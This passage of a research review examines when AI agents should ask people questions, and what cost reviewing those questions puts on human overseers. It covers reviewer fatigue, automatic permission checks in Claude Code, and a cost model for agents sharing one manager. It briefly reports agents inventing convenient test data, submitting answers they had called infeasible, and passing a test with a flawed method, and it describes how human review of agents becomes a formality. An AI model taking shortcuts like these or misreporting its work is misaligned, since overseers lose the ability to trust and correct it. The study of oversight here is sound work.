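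Two people, one of them the paper's first author, checked the rule by judging episodes without seeing its verdicts. Their agreement with the rule was between 0.90 and 1 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though the second person's score in one study was 0.79 before three keying errors were corrected. On a sample of 60 episodes, the second person found that altering the activations reduced the need for intervention by 81%, close to the rule's 87%. These checks support the verdicts and the reduction in interventions, but nobody tested whether the burden formula matches the effort supervisors experience.

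Only five of the 13 models were suitable for this method, so recognising that a request is clear but asking anyway may not be typical of small models. Three models asked on every clear request, and the method can't show whether they recognised that the requests were clear.

### Why coding agents do the opposite

By contrast, the leading coding agents of early 2026 mostly asked too few questions on HiL-Bench. Some asked fewer than two when three to five facts were missing. Several differences between the two experiments could explain the contrasting results.

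One likely reason is the models' training. When the Pisa researchers screened 11 models with the same prompts, Llama-3.2-3B asked a question on every clear request, while Phi-3-mini went ahead without asking on 99% of the ambiguous ones. Size doesn't explain the difference, since two models with about a billion parameters, OLMo-2-1B and gemma-3-1b, were also at opposite extremes. With the task, prompt and size much the same, training is the most likely cause, though the screening doesn't show which part of it is responsible. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) cites earlier work by Andukuri and colleagues that traces models' failure to ask to preference data, the human judgements of which responses are better. Coding models may also learn to continue without asking because they practise on many tasks with automatic tests and nobody to answer questions.

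Whether an agent asks also depends on the task. In the toy workspace, the agent can see all the items and must either ask or act at once. A coding agent can postpone a question, look for the answer or fill the gap with something plausible, and it may never treat the gap as a choice. In *The model won’t question your premise*, the developer Leth (2026) describes using Claude Code on an app that looks for foods that make its users ill. To test the app, the agent invented people who fell ill about half the times they ate the problem food, which made that food easy to find. Leth had never chosen that figure and noticed it only after many rounds of tuning. The earlier results no longer held with a milder, more realistic reaction. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how an agent can settle a question that nobody has noticed.

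The prompt and the surrounding program probably also cause some of the difference, since the Pisa format offers asking and acting as equal options, while some coding tools discourage questions.

Over-asking and under-asking may both happen because the model fails to act on what it has worked out. On HiL-Bench, Claude sometimes stated that a task was infeasible and submitted an answer anyway, which looks like the reverse of recognising that a request is clear and asking anyway. However, Zavattari and colleagues didn't examine any frontier models, so it isn't known whether recognising a clear request is also separate from deciding to ask in those models.

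Frontier agents that ask few questions may still tend to ask unnecessary ones. In Li and colleagues' web tasks, agents rarely asked questions, and most of those they did ask were not about the requirements the user had left out. HiL-Bench can't measure how often agents ask questions about complete tasks, because all its tasks have gaps. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) has the same limitation in its test of clarifying questions, where every request lacks crucial information. However, it deducts 4 of 10 points if the questions miss the most important gap, so a model can't get full marks by asking just any question. Researchers could test for over-asking directly by giving frontier agents complete and incomplete versions of the same coding tasks, varying the tool's instructions separately, and counting both unnecessary questions and failures to ask necessary ones.

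### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidance on how their models should behave, and it has to address both needless questions and failures to ask necessary ones. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate, giving the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in unspecified details themselves while carefully controlling the real-world effects of their actions.

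The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives models more room for judgement. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions to handle situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), new guidance explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what a person wants. An agent that does this well can avoid asking questions the user has already answered, although it may also rely on a preference that has since changed.

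*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), compares the new text with the old. By his account, a model should cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous request where possible, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. It should also check with the user when it predicts that they might not endorse their own request on reflection, as with an angry email. It may raise the concern, but it must not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as the user's actual decision. The rule about controlling side effects is now a default that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. This is a drawback for deciding whether to ask, because that decision depends so much on circumstances.

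Anthropic tells Claude that when a request leaves only minor details open, the person usually wants a reasonable attempt straight away rather than an interview. Some developers instead require the agent to interview them before it makes a plan.

Both companies' guidance fits the idea that a question is worth more when a wrong guess would do more harm. In the example of the draft for Sam, an agent following the guidance would send the only matching draft without asking, but would ask if there were two, since sending the wrong one may be hard to undo. Written guidance doesn't ensure that a model will behave this way. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully follow its guidance, and in the Pisa experiment Qwen asked more questions when instructed to avoid unnecessary ones.

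## What do agents' requests demand of the people who answer them?

Even a necessary question takes somebody's time, and the answer helps only if that person can judge the matter well. The time it takes and the quality of the judgment both depend on when and how the system involves the person, and on how many requests the person has already answered.

### Ways to involve a person

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that combines the main designs. An orchestrating model directs agents that browse the web, run code and handle files, and it treats the user as another member of the team.

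The user and the system first plan together. The orchestrating model asks a question if the request is unclear, then writes a plan as a list of steps in plain language. The user can edit the steps or ask for a different plan, and work starts only when the user accepts the plan. For example, a user who wants a charger for a Surface laptop may know that only Microsoft's site sells the official one, and can correct a plan that begins with Amazon. Planning takes the user's time at a stage when mistakes are still easy to correct, but it can't resolve problems that nobody foresees.

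Some actions also need the user's approval. The developer labels each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system always asks before uploading a file and never asks before scrolling. A click may be irreversible, so a language model judges whether to ask.

During the work, the orchestrating model can send the user a question or hand over a step, but its instructions are to try the other agents first. Mozannar and colleagues chose the wording of these instructions by using the system informally, because they had no data on when to interrupt someone. The user can also take over at any time by pausing the agent and operating its browser directly, for example to pick a different seat on a shuttle bus. This gives the user more control than a yes-or-no approval, but they have to notice that something needs changing.

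Twelve people tried the system for an hour, running three tasks at once. Six saw no need for it to ask approval before adding an item to a shopping cart, while four favored approvals for riskier actions such as payments. Three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan right after asking for the change. Five wanted more questions when a task was vague, and two preferred to get several questions at once. This small group objected more to trivial requests than to interruptions in general.

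### What Magentic-UI's questions gained

Mozannar and colleagues also measured the benefit of help on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that may require browsing, reading files and running code. GPT-4o ran the agents, and a language model played the user:

| Simulated user | Tasks solved | Tasks in which the agent asked for help | Requests in each of those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | – | – |
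| Stronger model (o4-mini) | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o with a human-written plan for each task | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

The agent rarely asked the user with the plan for help, making only about 0.11 requests per task. Those requests can't explain most of the 21.6-percentage-point rise in the success rate. The agent asked in 10% of tasks, so even if every request had turned a failure into a success, the rate would have risen by only 10 points.

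The rest must have come from the user's other contributions. The simulated user commented on plans before the work began, and it supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agents produced none. The human-written plans often contained the correct answer. The experimenters instructed the simulated user not to reveal it, and the user revealed it in only 6% of the tasks where the agents gave their own answer. That figure excludes the tasks that the user answered.

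An intervention rate of 10% therefore understates the oversight burden, because a real user would have to read a plan for every task. If that took one minute, each additional solved task would require about 4.6 minutes of reading (1/0.216), not counting time spent on questions. However, Mozannar and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real user can step in uninvited and the simulated one could not.

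### Waiting for a set number of failures

In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) tested a simple rule for when an agent should ask a human expert for help. Ten experienced Minecraft players served as experts for an agent in the game, each over 15 tasks. The agent divides a goal, such as crafting a stone pickaxe, into sub-tasks, and a sub-task fails if it takes too many steps. The agent calls the expert when the number of consecutive failures exceeds a threshold. The main experiments used a threshold of three, so the agent asked after the fourth consecutive failure.

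On the stone pickaxe task, raising the threshold from one to three cut the expert's share of total time from nearly 30% to 10%. Success fell sharply at thresholds above three. The agent may not know that mining stone requires a pickaxe, or that digging down is the best way to find stone, and it doesn't learn either fact from repeated attempts. On the easier task of crafting a wooden sword, success stayed at 100% up to a threshold of five.

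The expert's share of the time overstates how much the expert's work has fallen, because the share also falls when the agent wastes more time alone. The expert's time in seconds fell too, but on the pickaxe task it levelled off at about 50 to 60 seconds, roughly what a person needed to diagnose the problem and explain the solution. Once that time stops falling, raising the threshold further causes more tasks to fail without saving the expert any time.

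The way the agent presented its problem also made a large difference. In the simplest version, the expert read the agent's log and wrote advice. In the full version, a separate model put specific questions to the expert, followed up where necessary and turned the replies into a plan. Wang and colleagues had trained this model to consult a source of knowledge, using general questions with no Minecraft content. On the hard tasks, the results were:

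| How the expert helped | Success | Expert's time per task |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 10% | 0 |
| Read the agent's log and gave advice | 68% | 310 seconds |
| Answered questions from a 7-billion-parameter model | 78% | 122 seconds |
| Answered questions from a 32-billion-parameter model | 82% | 79 seconds |

The expert spent about 535 seconds reading logs for each additional solved task (310/0.58), compared with about 110 seconds answering the larger model's questions (79/0.72). At $60 an hour, that time costs about $8.90 and $1.80, respectively. Timing began when the expert started reading, so these figures leave out the time needed to stop other work and return to it. Fifteen tasks are also too few to establish how well an expert answers after a hundred requests.

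### How many requests can one person judge?

A person who takes two minutes per request and works without a break can answer 240 requests in eight hours. If 300 arrive every day, 60 are left over each day, and after five days the backlog is 300 requests, or ten hours of work. To keep up within the same eight hours, the reviewer must average 96 seconds per request, or less than a minute if 500 arrive each day.

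*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that rules requiring human oversight, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, assume that reviewers can scrutinise whatever they approve. It concludes that review becomes a formality once there is persistently more to review than reviewers can handle, so organisations should limit what enters review.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports a simulation in which sending more actions to a human reviewer can make a system less safe. An automatic guard gives each of a coding agent's actions a risk score and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. The reviewer judges perfectly up to a set number of requests, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action drops by 2 percentage points with every request, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would have a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at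 the 45th request and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran this model on 125 actions and varied the guard's threshold:

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions reviewed at the safest setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
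| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A guard that sends the reviewer too few actions mistakenly lets dangerous ones through, and one that sends too many tires the reviewer. In this model, a harmless request can make the reviewer miss more dangerous actions later, even if it takes no time to answer. If a reviewer who is already tiring has ten dangerous actions still to judge, one more harmless request beforehand lowers the chance of catching each by 0.02, so on average 0.2 more get through.

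As Turan acknowledges, the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire in this way. No human reviewers took part. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, so the percentages are not suitable settings to copy. The simulation does show that the safest policy depends on how quickly reviewers' judgement declines, which an operator would have to measure.

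Reviewers may also disagree about which actions to stop. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in three roles, and the labels agreed across roles with a kappa of only 0.52. The model labeled 87 actions safe in the pragmatic role but 45 in the cautious one. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this, but designers can't assume that every request has one correct answer.

### Experts whose accuracy changes

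The basic rule in learning to defer gives each case to the model or the expert, whichever is more likely to be right, and assumes that the expert's accuracy is fixed over time. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed accuracy with a curve that rises briefly as the expert warms up and then falls with each case they handle.

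In one of their example curves, the expert's accuracy peaks at 95%. In a session of 100 cases, it would fall to about 92% after the expert had handled 20 cases, 73% after 50 and 53% after 80. If the classifier has a 75% chance of being right on a case, the basic rule favours the expert for roughly the first 47 cases and the classifier after that. The system can do better by planning ahead, because every case it gives the expert lowers the expert's accuracy on later ones. An easy case early on may not justify that loss. Zhang and colleagues therefore train the system by reinforcement learning, with the expert's workload as an input and limits on how many cases the expert receives.

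The method was generally more accurate than four others that assume an expert's performance stays constant, at every division of work between person and machine, on four sets of images. The experiment simulated the human answers using the same family of curves that the method trained on, so it doesn't test whether real experts follow those curves. The curves also leave out recovery within a session, so taking a break has no effect on the simulated expert.

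Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe a system that adjusts how readily it defers based on whether the expert's recent answers were right, without assuming a particular curve. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. In a large set of image labels, they found nine annotators who had passed the attention checks but lost more than 10 points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions. These nine examples don't show how common such a decline is.

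On image classification, chest X-rays and hate speech detection, the system beat a standard one that ignores time. The experts were again simulated, although some of the accuracy curves came from real annotators. The system's main requirement is feedback, because it can measure experts' accuracy only on cases it has passed to them, and only after somebody has verified the answers. If it stops consulting a tired expert, it gets no new evidence that the expert has recovered.

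Feedback is harder to get on an agent's requests than on X-rays, because nobody may ever find out whether an approval was a mistake. An operator can create feedback by planting requests with a known right answer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing reviewers this way and setting a maximum load for each one. When requests exceed that load, the operator should slow the agents down, pause the less important agents or add reviewers.

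### How people respond to coding agents

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the requested actions are probably safe, so that figure doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Once per session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

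The testers caught less over time, as Turan assumes, but they started out much worse than Turan's reviewer, who is perfect when fresh and still catches 20% when exhausted. The testers caught less than 20% from the beginning. Even if they had kept up their early rate, they would have approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the main problem here. However, they weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than people with something to lose.

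Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Plans come up less often and may give users more to judge, which could explain the difference, but they may also contain more to disagree with.

People change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. In usage data Anthropic published in February 2026, newer users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic attributes this pattern to experienced users intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. Interruptions may also have risen because agents make more mistakes when working unchecked, or because experienced users attempt harder tasks.

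Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In some of those cases, the agent had probably asked too little, leaving the user to notice the gap. The next most common reason, at 17%, was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. As tasks became more complex, Claude stopped for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it stopped more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that these stops may not come at the right moments.

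The amount of work people have to supervise is growing quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that active users of OpenAI's agent Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that agents are working longer on harder tasks, and that the number of individual users who aren't developers has risen 137-fold since August 2025. Some of these non-developers will have to approve commands they can't evaluate, even if they receive few requests.

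Little research covers how people supervise agents at work. Most studies either test people on artificial checking tasks or discuss oversight in general terms, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), for which Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers.

### Responsibility without the means to supervise

A harder objection to these designs is that they make users responsible for failures users cannot prevent. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, argue that a supervisor needs to know what the system can do and how it fails, see what it is doing, control how it works, and be able to step in on time. Developers concentrate on the ability to step in because a pause button or an approval prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. But a person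 who can't tell that something is wrong has no reason to press the button. When the agent fails, the user takes the blame and becomes what Passi and Singh call a "moral crumple zone", a term from Madeleine Clare Elish that compares the person to the part of a car that absorbs a crash.

Their first example is about seeing what the agent did. Researchers asked the five agents in Magentic-One which two US presidents' birth cities are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, reading them would take half an hour, compared with the two minutes per request in the earlier calculation.

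In another example, from a biology laboratory that tests agents, the agent had to compare how fruit flies moved with a light on and off by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the group. It instead used one fly's data to represent them all, and by luck the result was close enough to pass the test. A reviewer who saw only the result would have approved it, and a reviewer with the full record could have caught the error only if they knew why the method was wrong.

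A well-chosen cue can make the judgement much easier. In another task, the agent had to work out when a walking fly's legs were on the ground. The lead researcher could check a plot of the left and right front legs at a glance, because their movements should alternate. But the plot could still look right if every label was one video frame late. These cases come from one laboratory and don't measure how often the difficulty occurs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes a similar argument about agents in general. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate and safe, and in practice they approve request after request until they stop paying close attention.

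One response is to send people fewer, better-timed requests. Anthropic's auto mode replaces routine permission requests with an automatic check, and has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026. The check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks risky ones. After a block, Claude finds another way or asks the user. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with 1,053 testers.

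By Anthropic's counts, the testers refused only six commands that the automatic check allowed, so adding human approval to that check would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. For commands like these, asking a person every time adds much burden and almost no safety. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have differed in other ways.

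Fewer requests also leave more time for each. If a filter passed on only the most important 3% of 500 daily requests, and picked the right ones, a reviewer would have 32 minutes for each of the remaining 15. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, an AI filter brings back the risk of AI mistakes that the review was supposed to contain, while human filtering uses up the reviewers' capacity. Willison (2026), a software developer, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the automatic check would have missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

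Better timing reduces the load on users but doesn't give them the knowledge to judge the requests that remain. Passi and Singh accept that reviewing every action would defeat the purpose of an agent. They ask developers to let users click on part of a result to see the steps that led to it, and they ask employers to give supervisors time, training and the authority to stop an agent. They also warn that a more reliable agent can be harder to supervise because people become complacent, so a reviewer with 15 requests a day may not examine each one carefully.

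Critics and defenders of better-timed requests therefore agree on much of the design. They still disagree about who is responsible for the mistakes an automatic check misses. If the check allows a harmful command, the user never saw a request and can't have approved it, so the company that built the check and the organisation that chose to rely on it are more plausibly responsible than the user.

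## How should several agents share one person's attention?

When someone runs several agents at once, more than one may need their help at the same moment. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents concurrently at some point each week. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* gives the example of two coding agents working for the same person. One needs to know which time zone to use in a report on each day's sales. The other, which is programming a checkout, asks whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both stop work, and one has to wait while the person answers the other.

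Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, roughly estimate how many robots one person can handle by dividing the time a robot works usefully after receiving a command by the time the person spends on it. By the same method, a person could run five agents if each works for 20 minutes after a four-minute exchange. But the person also has to monitor the robots, choose which one to help and recall what it was doing, so the time spent on each robot probably rises as robots are added. Once the person's attention is fully used, extra robots add nothing and may make the team less effective.

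This estimate is an average, so it can't determine which agents should ask or whose question should come first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang) studies both decisions.

### A manager with several purchasing agents

In their model, a procurement manager has several agents, each handling one purchase. To finish, an agent has to do some independent work, such as calculating the full cost of each offer, and learn one missing requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. The requirement may be in the records of earlier orders, or the manager may be the only source.

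In each period, an agent can either search the records once, do one unit of independent work, or wait. It can also send the manager a question, which stays open until the manager answers it or the agent finds the answer and withdraws it. The agent can keep working or searching while its question is open. The manager is available in each period with probability a, and when available answers at most one question.

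Every task is eventually finished, so the aim is to minimise the expected total cost, which has four parts:

- w, the cost of delay for each period in which a task is unfinished (higher for urgent tasks)
- c, the cost of each search
- κ, the cost of interrupting the manager with a question
- η, the cost of the manager's time for each answer

A question that the agent withdraws before the manager takes it up costs κ but not η.

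### When to stop searching and ask

Let p be the probability that the records contain the requirement, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

The numerator is the probability that the requirement is in the records, k searches miss it and the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that k searches fail, either because they miss the requirement or because the records don't contain it. If a single search can miss the requirement, each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain it, so q(k) falls.

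The simplest case is an agent that has finished its independent work. Suppose that delay costs 1 per period, an answer costs 1, a search costs 0.1 and the manager is available half the time. Let p be 0.6 and α be 0.5. If the agent has already asked and the manager is unavailable, it can search again or simply wait. A successful search saves the cost of an answer and an average wait of two more periods, 3 in total. The agent should therefore search as long as

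q(k) × (η + w/a) > c,

which here means that q(k) must be above about 3.3%. It is 4.3% after four failures and 2.2% after five, so the agent should stop searching after the fifth.

An agent that hasn't asked yet has a different threshold, because a successful search also saves the cost of the interruption. The table gives the highest interruption cost at which it should ask instead of searching again:

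| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next search succeeds | Ask now if interrupting costs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 21% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 14% | 6.0 |
| 3 | 8% | 11.7 |
| 4 | 4% | 23.0 |
| 5 | 2% | 46.1 |
| 6 | 1% | 93.1 |

If an interruption costs 1.5, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. If it costs 8, the agent should ask after three failed searches. If it costs 60, the agent should search six times before asking, although an agent that had already asked would stop searching after five. Searching is worth less after asking because finding the answer no longer avoids the interruption.

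### Other work can be a reason to ask sooner

Wang, Liu and Wang prove that having other work to do can increase an agent's need for a quick answer. In their example, delay, interruption and answers each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the manager is available half the time. The records contain the requirement with probability 0.5, and one search reveals whether they do.

If the agent has no other work, searching first costs 1.1 for the period and the search. Half the time the search fails, which adds 1 for the interruption, 1 for the answer and 2 for the average wait. The expected total is 1.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.1, compared with 3.3 for asking at once and searching only if the manager is unavailable, so the agent should search first.

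Asking at once becomes the better choice when the agent also has one unit of independent work to do. If the agent searches first and succeeds, it still needs another period for the work, which raises the expected cost of searching first by 0.5, to 3.6. If it asks at once and the manager is available, it can do the work while the manager answers. The work then adds a period only when the manager is unavailable and the search succeeds, which happens a quarter of the time, so asking at once has an expected cost of 3.55. Switching from searching first to asking at once raises the probability that the manager has to answer from 0.5 to 0.75.

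An agent that still has to calculate costs should therefore ask about the delivery time straight away, while one with nothing else to do should check the old orders first. With these costs, the reversal occurs only when p is between 0.42 and 0.525. But when a search could miss the requirement and was therefore worth repeating, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings tested.

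### Letting agents withdraw questions

Some systems treat a question as a handoff, so the agent stops looking for the answer once it asks. In the same example with one unit of work, asking at once then costs 4 and searching first costs 3.6, because an agent that asks gives up the chance to find the requirement itself. If the agent can keep searching after it asks and withdraw its question, asking at once costs 3.55.

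Withdrawal lowers the total cost here but increases the number of answers the manager gives. Faster completion saves 0.75 and fewer searches save 0.05, while interruptions cost 0.50 more and answers 0.25 more. The manager's burden, counting interruptions and answers, rises from 1.00 to 1.75. If somebody else benefits from the faster purchase, the manager could reasonably prefer the system without withdrawal, despite its higher total cost. The net saving is only 0.05, and it would disappear if an answer cost 1.2 instead of 1.

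Letting agents withdraw can never raise the lowest achievable cost, since they can always ignore the option. When searches could be repeated, withdrawal lowered that cost in every setting tested, by 1.9% to 6.6% on average, and the manager also answered more questions in 19% to 40% of settings. A low intervention rate is therefore poor evidence that agents use a person's time well, because they may be searching too long while their tasks wait.

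### Which question should come first?

The simplest way to order the questions is to score each one based on its own task, such as its urgency, and answer the highest first. In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) studied robots that can get stuck partway through a task, and worked out when scoring each robot is a sound way to allocate human operators.

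Purchasing agents differ from these robots because they may find the answer themselves while they wait. Wang, Liu and Wang use three tasks to prove that no score computed separately for each task can always choose the right question:

| Task | Cost of delay per period | Chance that the records contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The manager is always available, and the agents have no other work. One search finds the answer if the records contain it. A search costs 0.01, and an interruption and an answer cost 0.05 each.

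With only A and B, the expected cost is 6.100 if the manager answers A first while B searches and 6.135 if the manager answers B first while A searches, so A should come first. When C joins them, the expected cost is 7.650 if the manager answers A first and 7.360 if the manager answers B first, so B should come first.

The reversal happens because C always needs the manager. If the manager answers A first, B's search fails 90% of the time, and C then waits an extra period behind B. That adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the expected cost. If the manager answers B first, A's search fails only 25% of the time, so C's extra wait adds only 0.125. The difference of 0.325 outweighs the 0.035 advantage of answering A first. A score based only on each task's own details can't produce both orders, because A and B are the same in both cases.

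Such reversals are rare. In 3,942 random sets of three tasks, adding the third changed which of the other two should come first in 2.0% of cases and changed the best decision in 0.8%. A good approximate score for each task would therefore usually put the right question first, even though the proof rules out a perfect one.

### Putting a price on shared attention

In principle, a computer can find the best plan for any number of tasks by working backwards, but the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang, Liu and Wang instead solve the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks. Their pairwise policy then works as follows:

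1. For each task, calculate the lowest expected cost if it had a manager to itself.
2. For each pair of tasks, calculate the lowest expected cost if the two shared a manager, and subtract their separate costs. The difference is the pair's price of shared attention.
3. Estimate the cost of any situation by adding all the separate costs and all the pair prices.
4. In each period, choose the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

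For example, suppose two agents have finished their other work and can get their requirements only from a manager who is available half the time. Each period of delay loses 4 units of value for the first agent and 1 for the second. The manager should answer the first agent's question first because it is more urgent. The second agent then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the manager adds a loss of 2 units.

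The estimate is exact when at most two requirements are missing. In the example with A, B and C, any first answer leaves at most two missing, so the policy compares the possible first answers correctly.

If no remaining search can succeed and only the manager can supply what is missing, the pairwise policy's expected cost is at most twice the lowest possible. The proof derives two lower bounds on the cost of any policy, one from the agents' remaining work and one from the queue for answers, and shows that the pairwise policy costs no more than their sum. The policy was optimal in 175 of 180 test cases of this kind and never more than 6% above the optimum. The paper has no comparable guarantee for cases where searches may still succeed. It offers a check for individual cases instead, which takes about as much computation as finding the best plan.

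Looking only at pairs of agents can miss a shortage that affects a larger group. Suppose that 12 agents each have nine periods of work left and the manager answers one question per period. Any two agents can get their answers before they finish working, but not all 12 can. Every pair price is therefore zero, which makes answering now and answering later look equally good. If the policy broke this tie by waiting, its cost would be 163, compared with an optimum of 114. The policy therefore breaks ties in favour of answering, which is optimal in this example.

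### How much coordination saves

The main test used 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each. It compared the pairwise policy with three simple rules and with a solo policy, which plans as if each agent had its own manager:

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
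| Solo policy | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% | 30.6% |

The savings of 18% to 31% over the simple rules come mostly from weighing searches against questions for each agent, which the solo policy also does. Accounting for the agents' shared use of one person's attention saves only another 1.1% on average with so few tasks. That saving grows with the number of agents. In separate simulations, it rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. With 48 tasks, each decision took about 44 milliseconds on a laptop.

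Each simple rule does badly under different conditions. Always asking about the most urgent task cost 6.3% more than the optimum when the manager was always available, but 60.1% more when the manager was available a quarter of the time. Searching once before asking did worst when the manager was always available, because the agents delayed questions the manager could have answered immediately. A team that doesn't want to build a controller could therefore have its agents ask freely when someone is available and search more when nobody is. According to *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, the restaurant booking company OpenTable already has customer-service agents whose thresholds for involving a person can change when staff are short.

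### The test with language-model agents

Wang, Liu and Wang also had language-model agents compare supplier quotes and search six-document packets for the purchase requirement, with a script playing the manager. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol carried out every step for the agents, while the policies decided when each agent searched, worked or asked. Each case had four equally urgent purchases with two units of work each. The records contained the requirement with probability 0.3, and a search found it 80% of the time if it was there. The table gives the average cost over ten cases in each setting:

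| Manager available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Solo policy | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The pairwise policy clearly beat the solo policy only when the manager was scarce and searches were expensive. A first search succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. For an agent that has finished its work and is waiting for the manager, success would save an answer costing 0.5 and an average wait of four periods. The expected saving is 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08, which is less than the search cost of 1.5, so the solo policy never searches. But if another agent also needs the manager, a successful search can save that agent four periods of waiting too.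 The expected saving rises to 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04, so the search is worthwhile. In this setting, the pairwise policy made 3.6 searches and asked 3.0 questions per case, while the solo policy asked all four.

The saving over the solo policy averaged 11.2% across the ten cases, but with a standard deviation of 27.2%, because the cost depends heavily on when the manager is available. Ten cases alone would be weak evidence, but the agents made no mistakes, so the run followed the mathematical model exactly, and 5,000 simulated cases gave a similar average saving of 9.4%.

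The agents extracted all 640 sets of quotes correctly, calculated all 640 sets of costs and chose the right supplier every time. They also recognised all 91 packets that contained the requirement and rejected all 276 that didn't. The experiment therefore shows that the coordination works when agents can tell whether a search has succeeded. It provides little evidence about agents that mistake an outdated document for the answer.

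### What the model assumes

The controller needs estimates of how likely the records are to contain an answer, how likely a search is to find it and how often the manager is available. Wang, Liu and Wang gave it wrong values in 144 of the four-task cases. The average gap from the optimum rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, but the worst-case gap rose from 1.76% to 10.26%. When the estimate of the manager's availability was 0.2 too low, the solo policy did slightly better than the pairwise one.

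In the model, every answer is also correct, however many questions the manager has dealt with. Agents cannot act on a guess, although guessing and redoing the work if necessary could take less effort than either searching or asking. Allowing guesses would introduce the risk that agents ask too rarely, which the model excludes.

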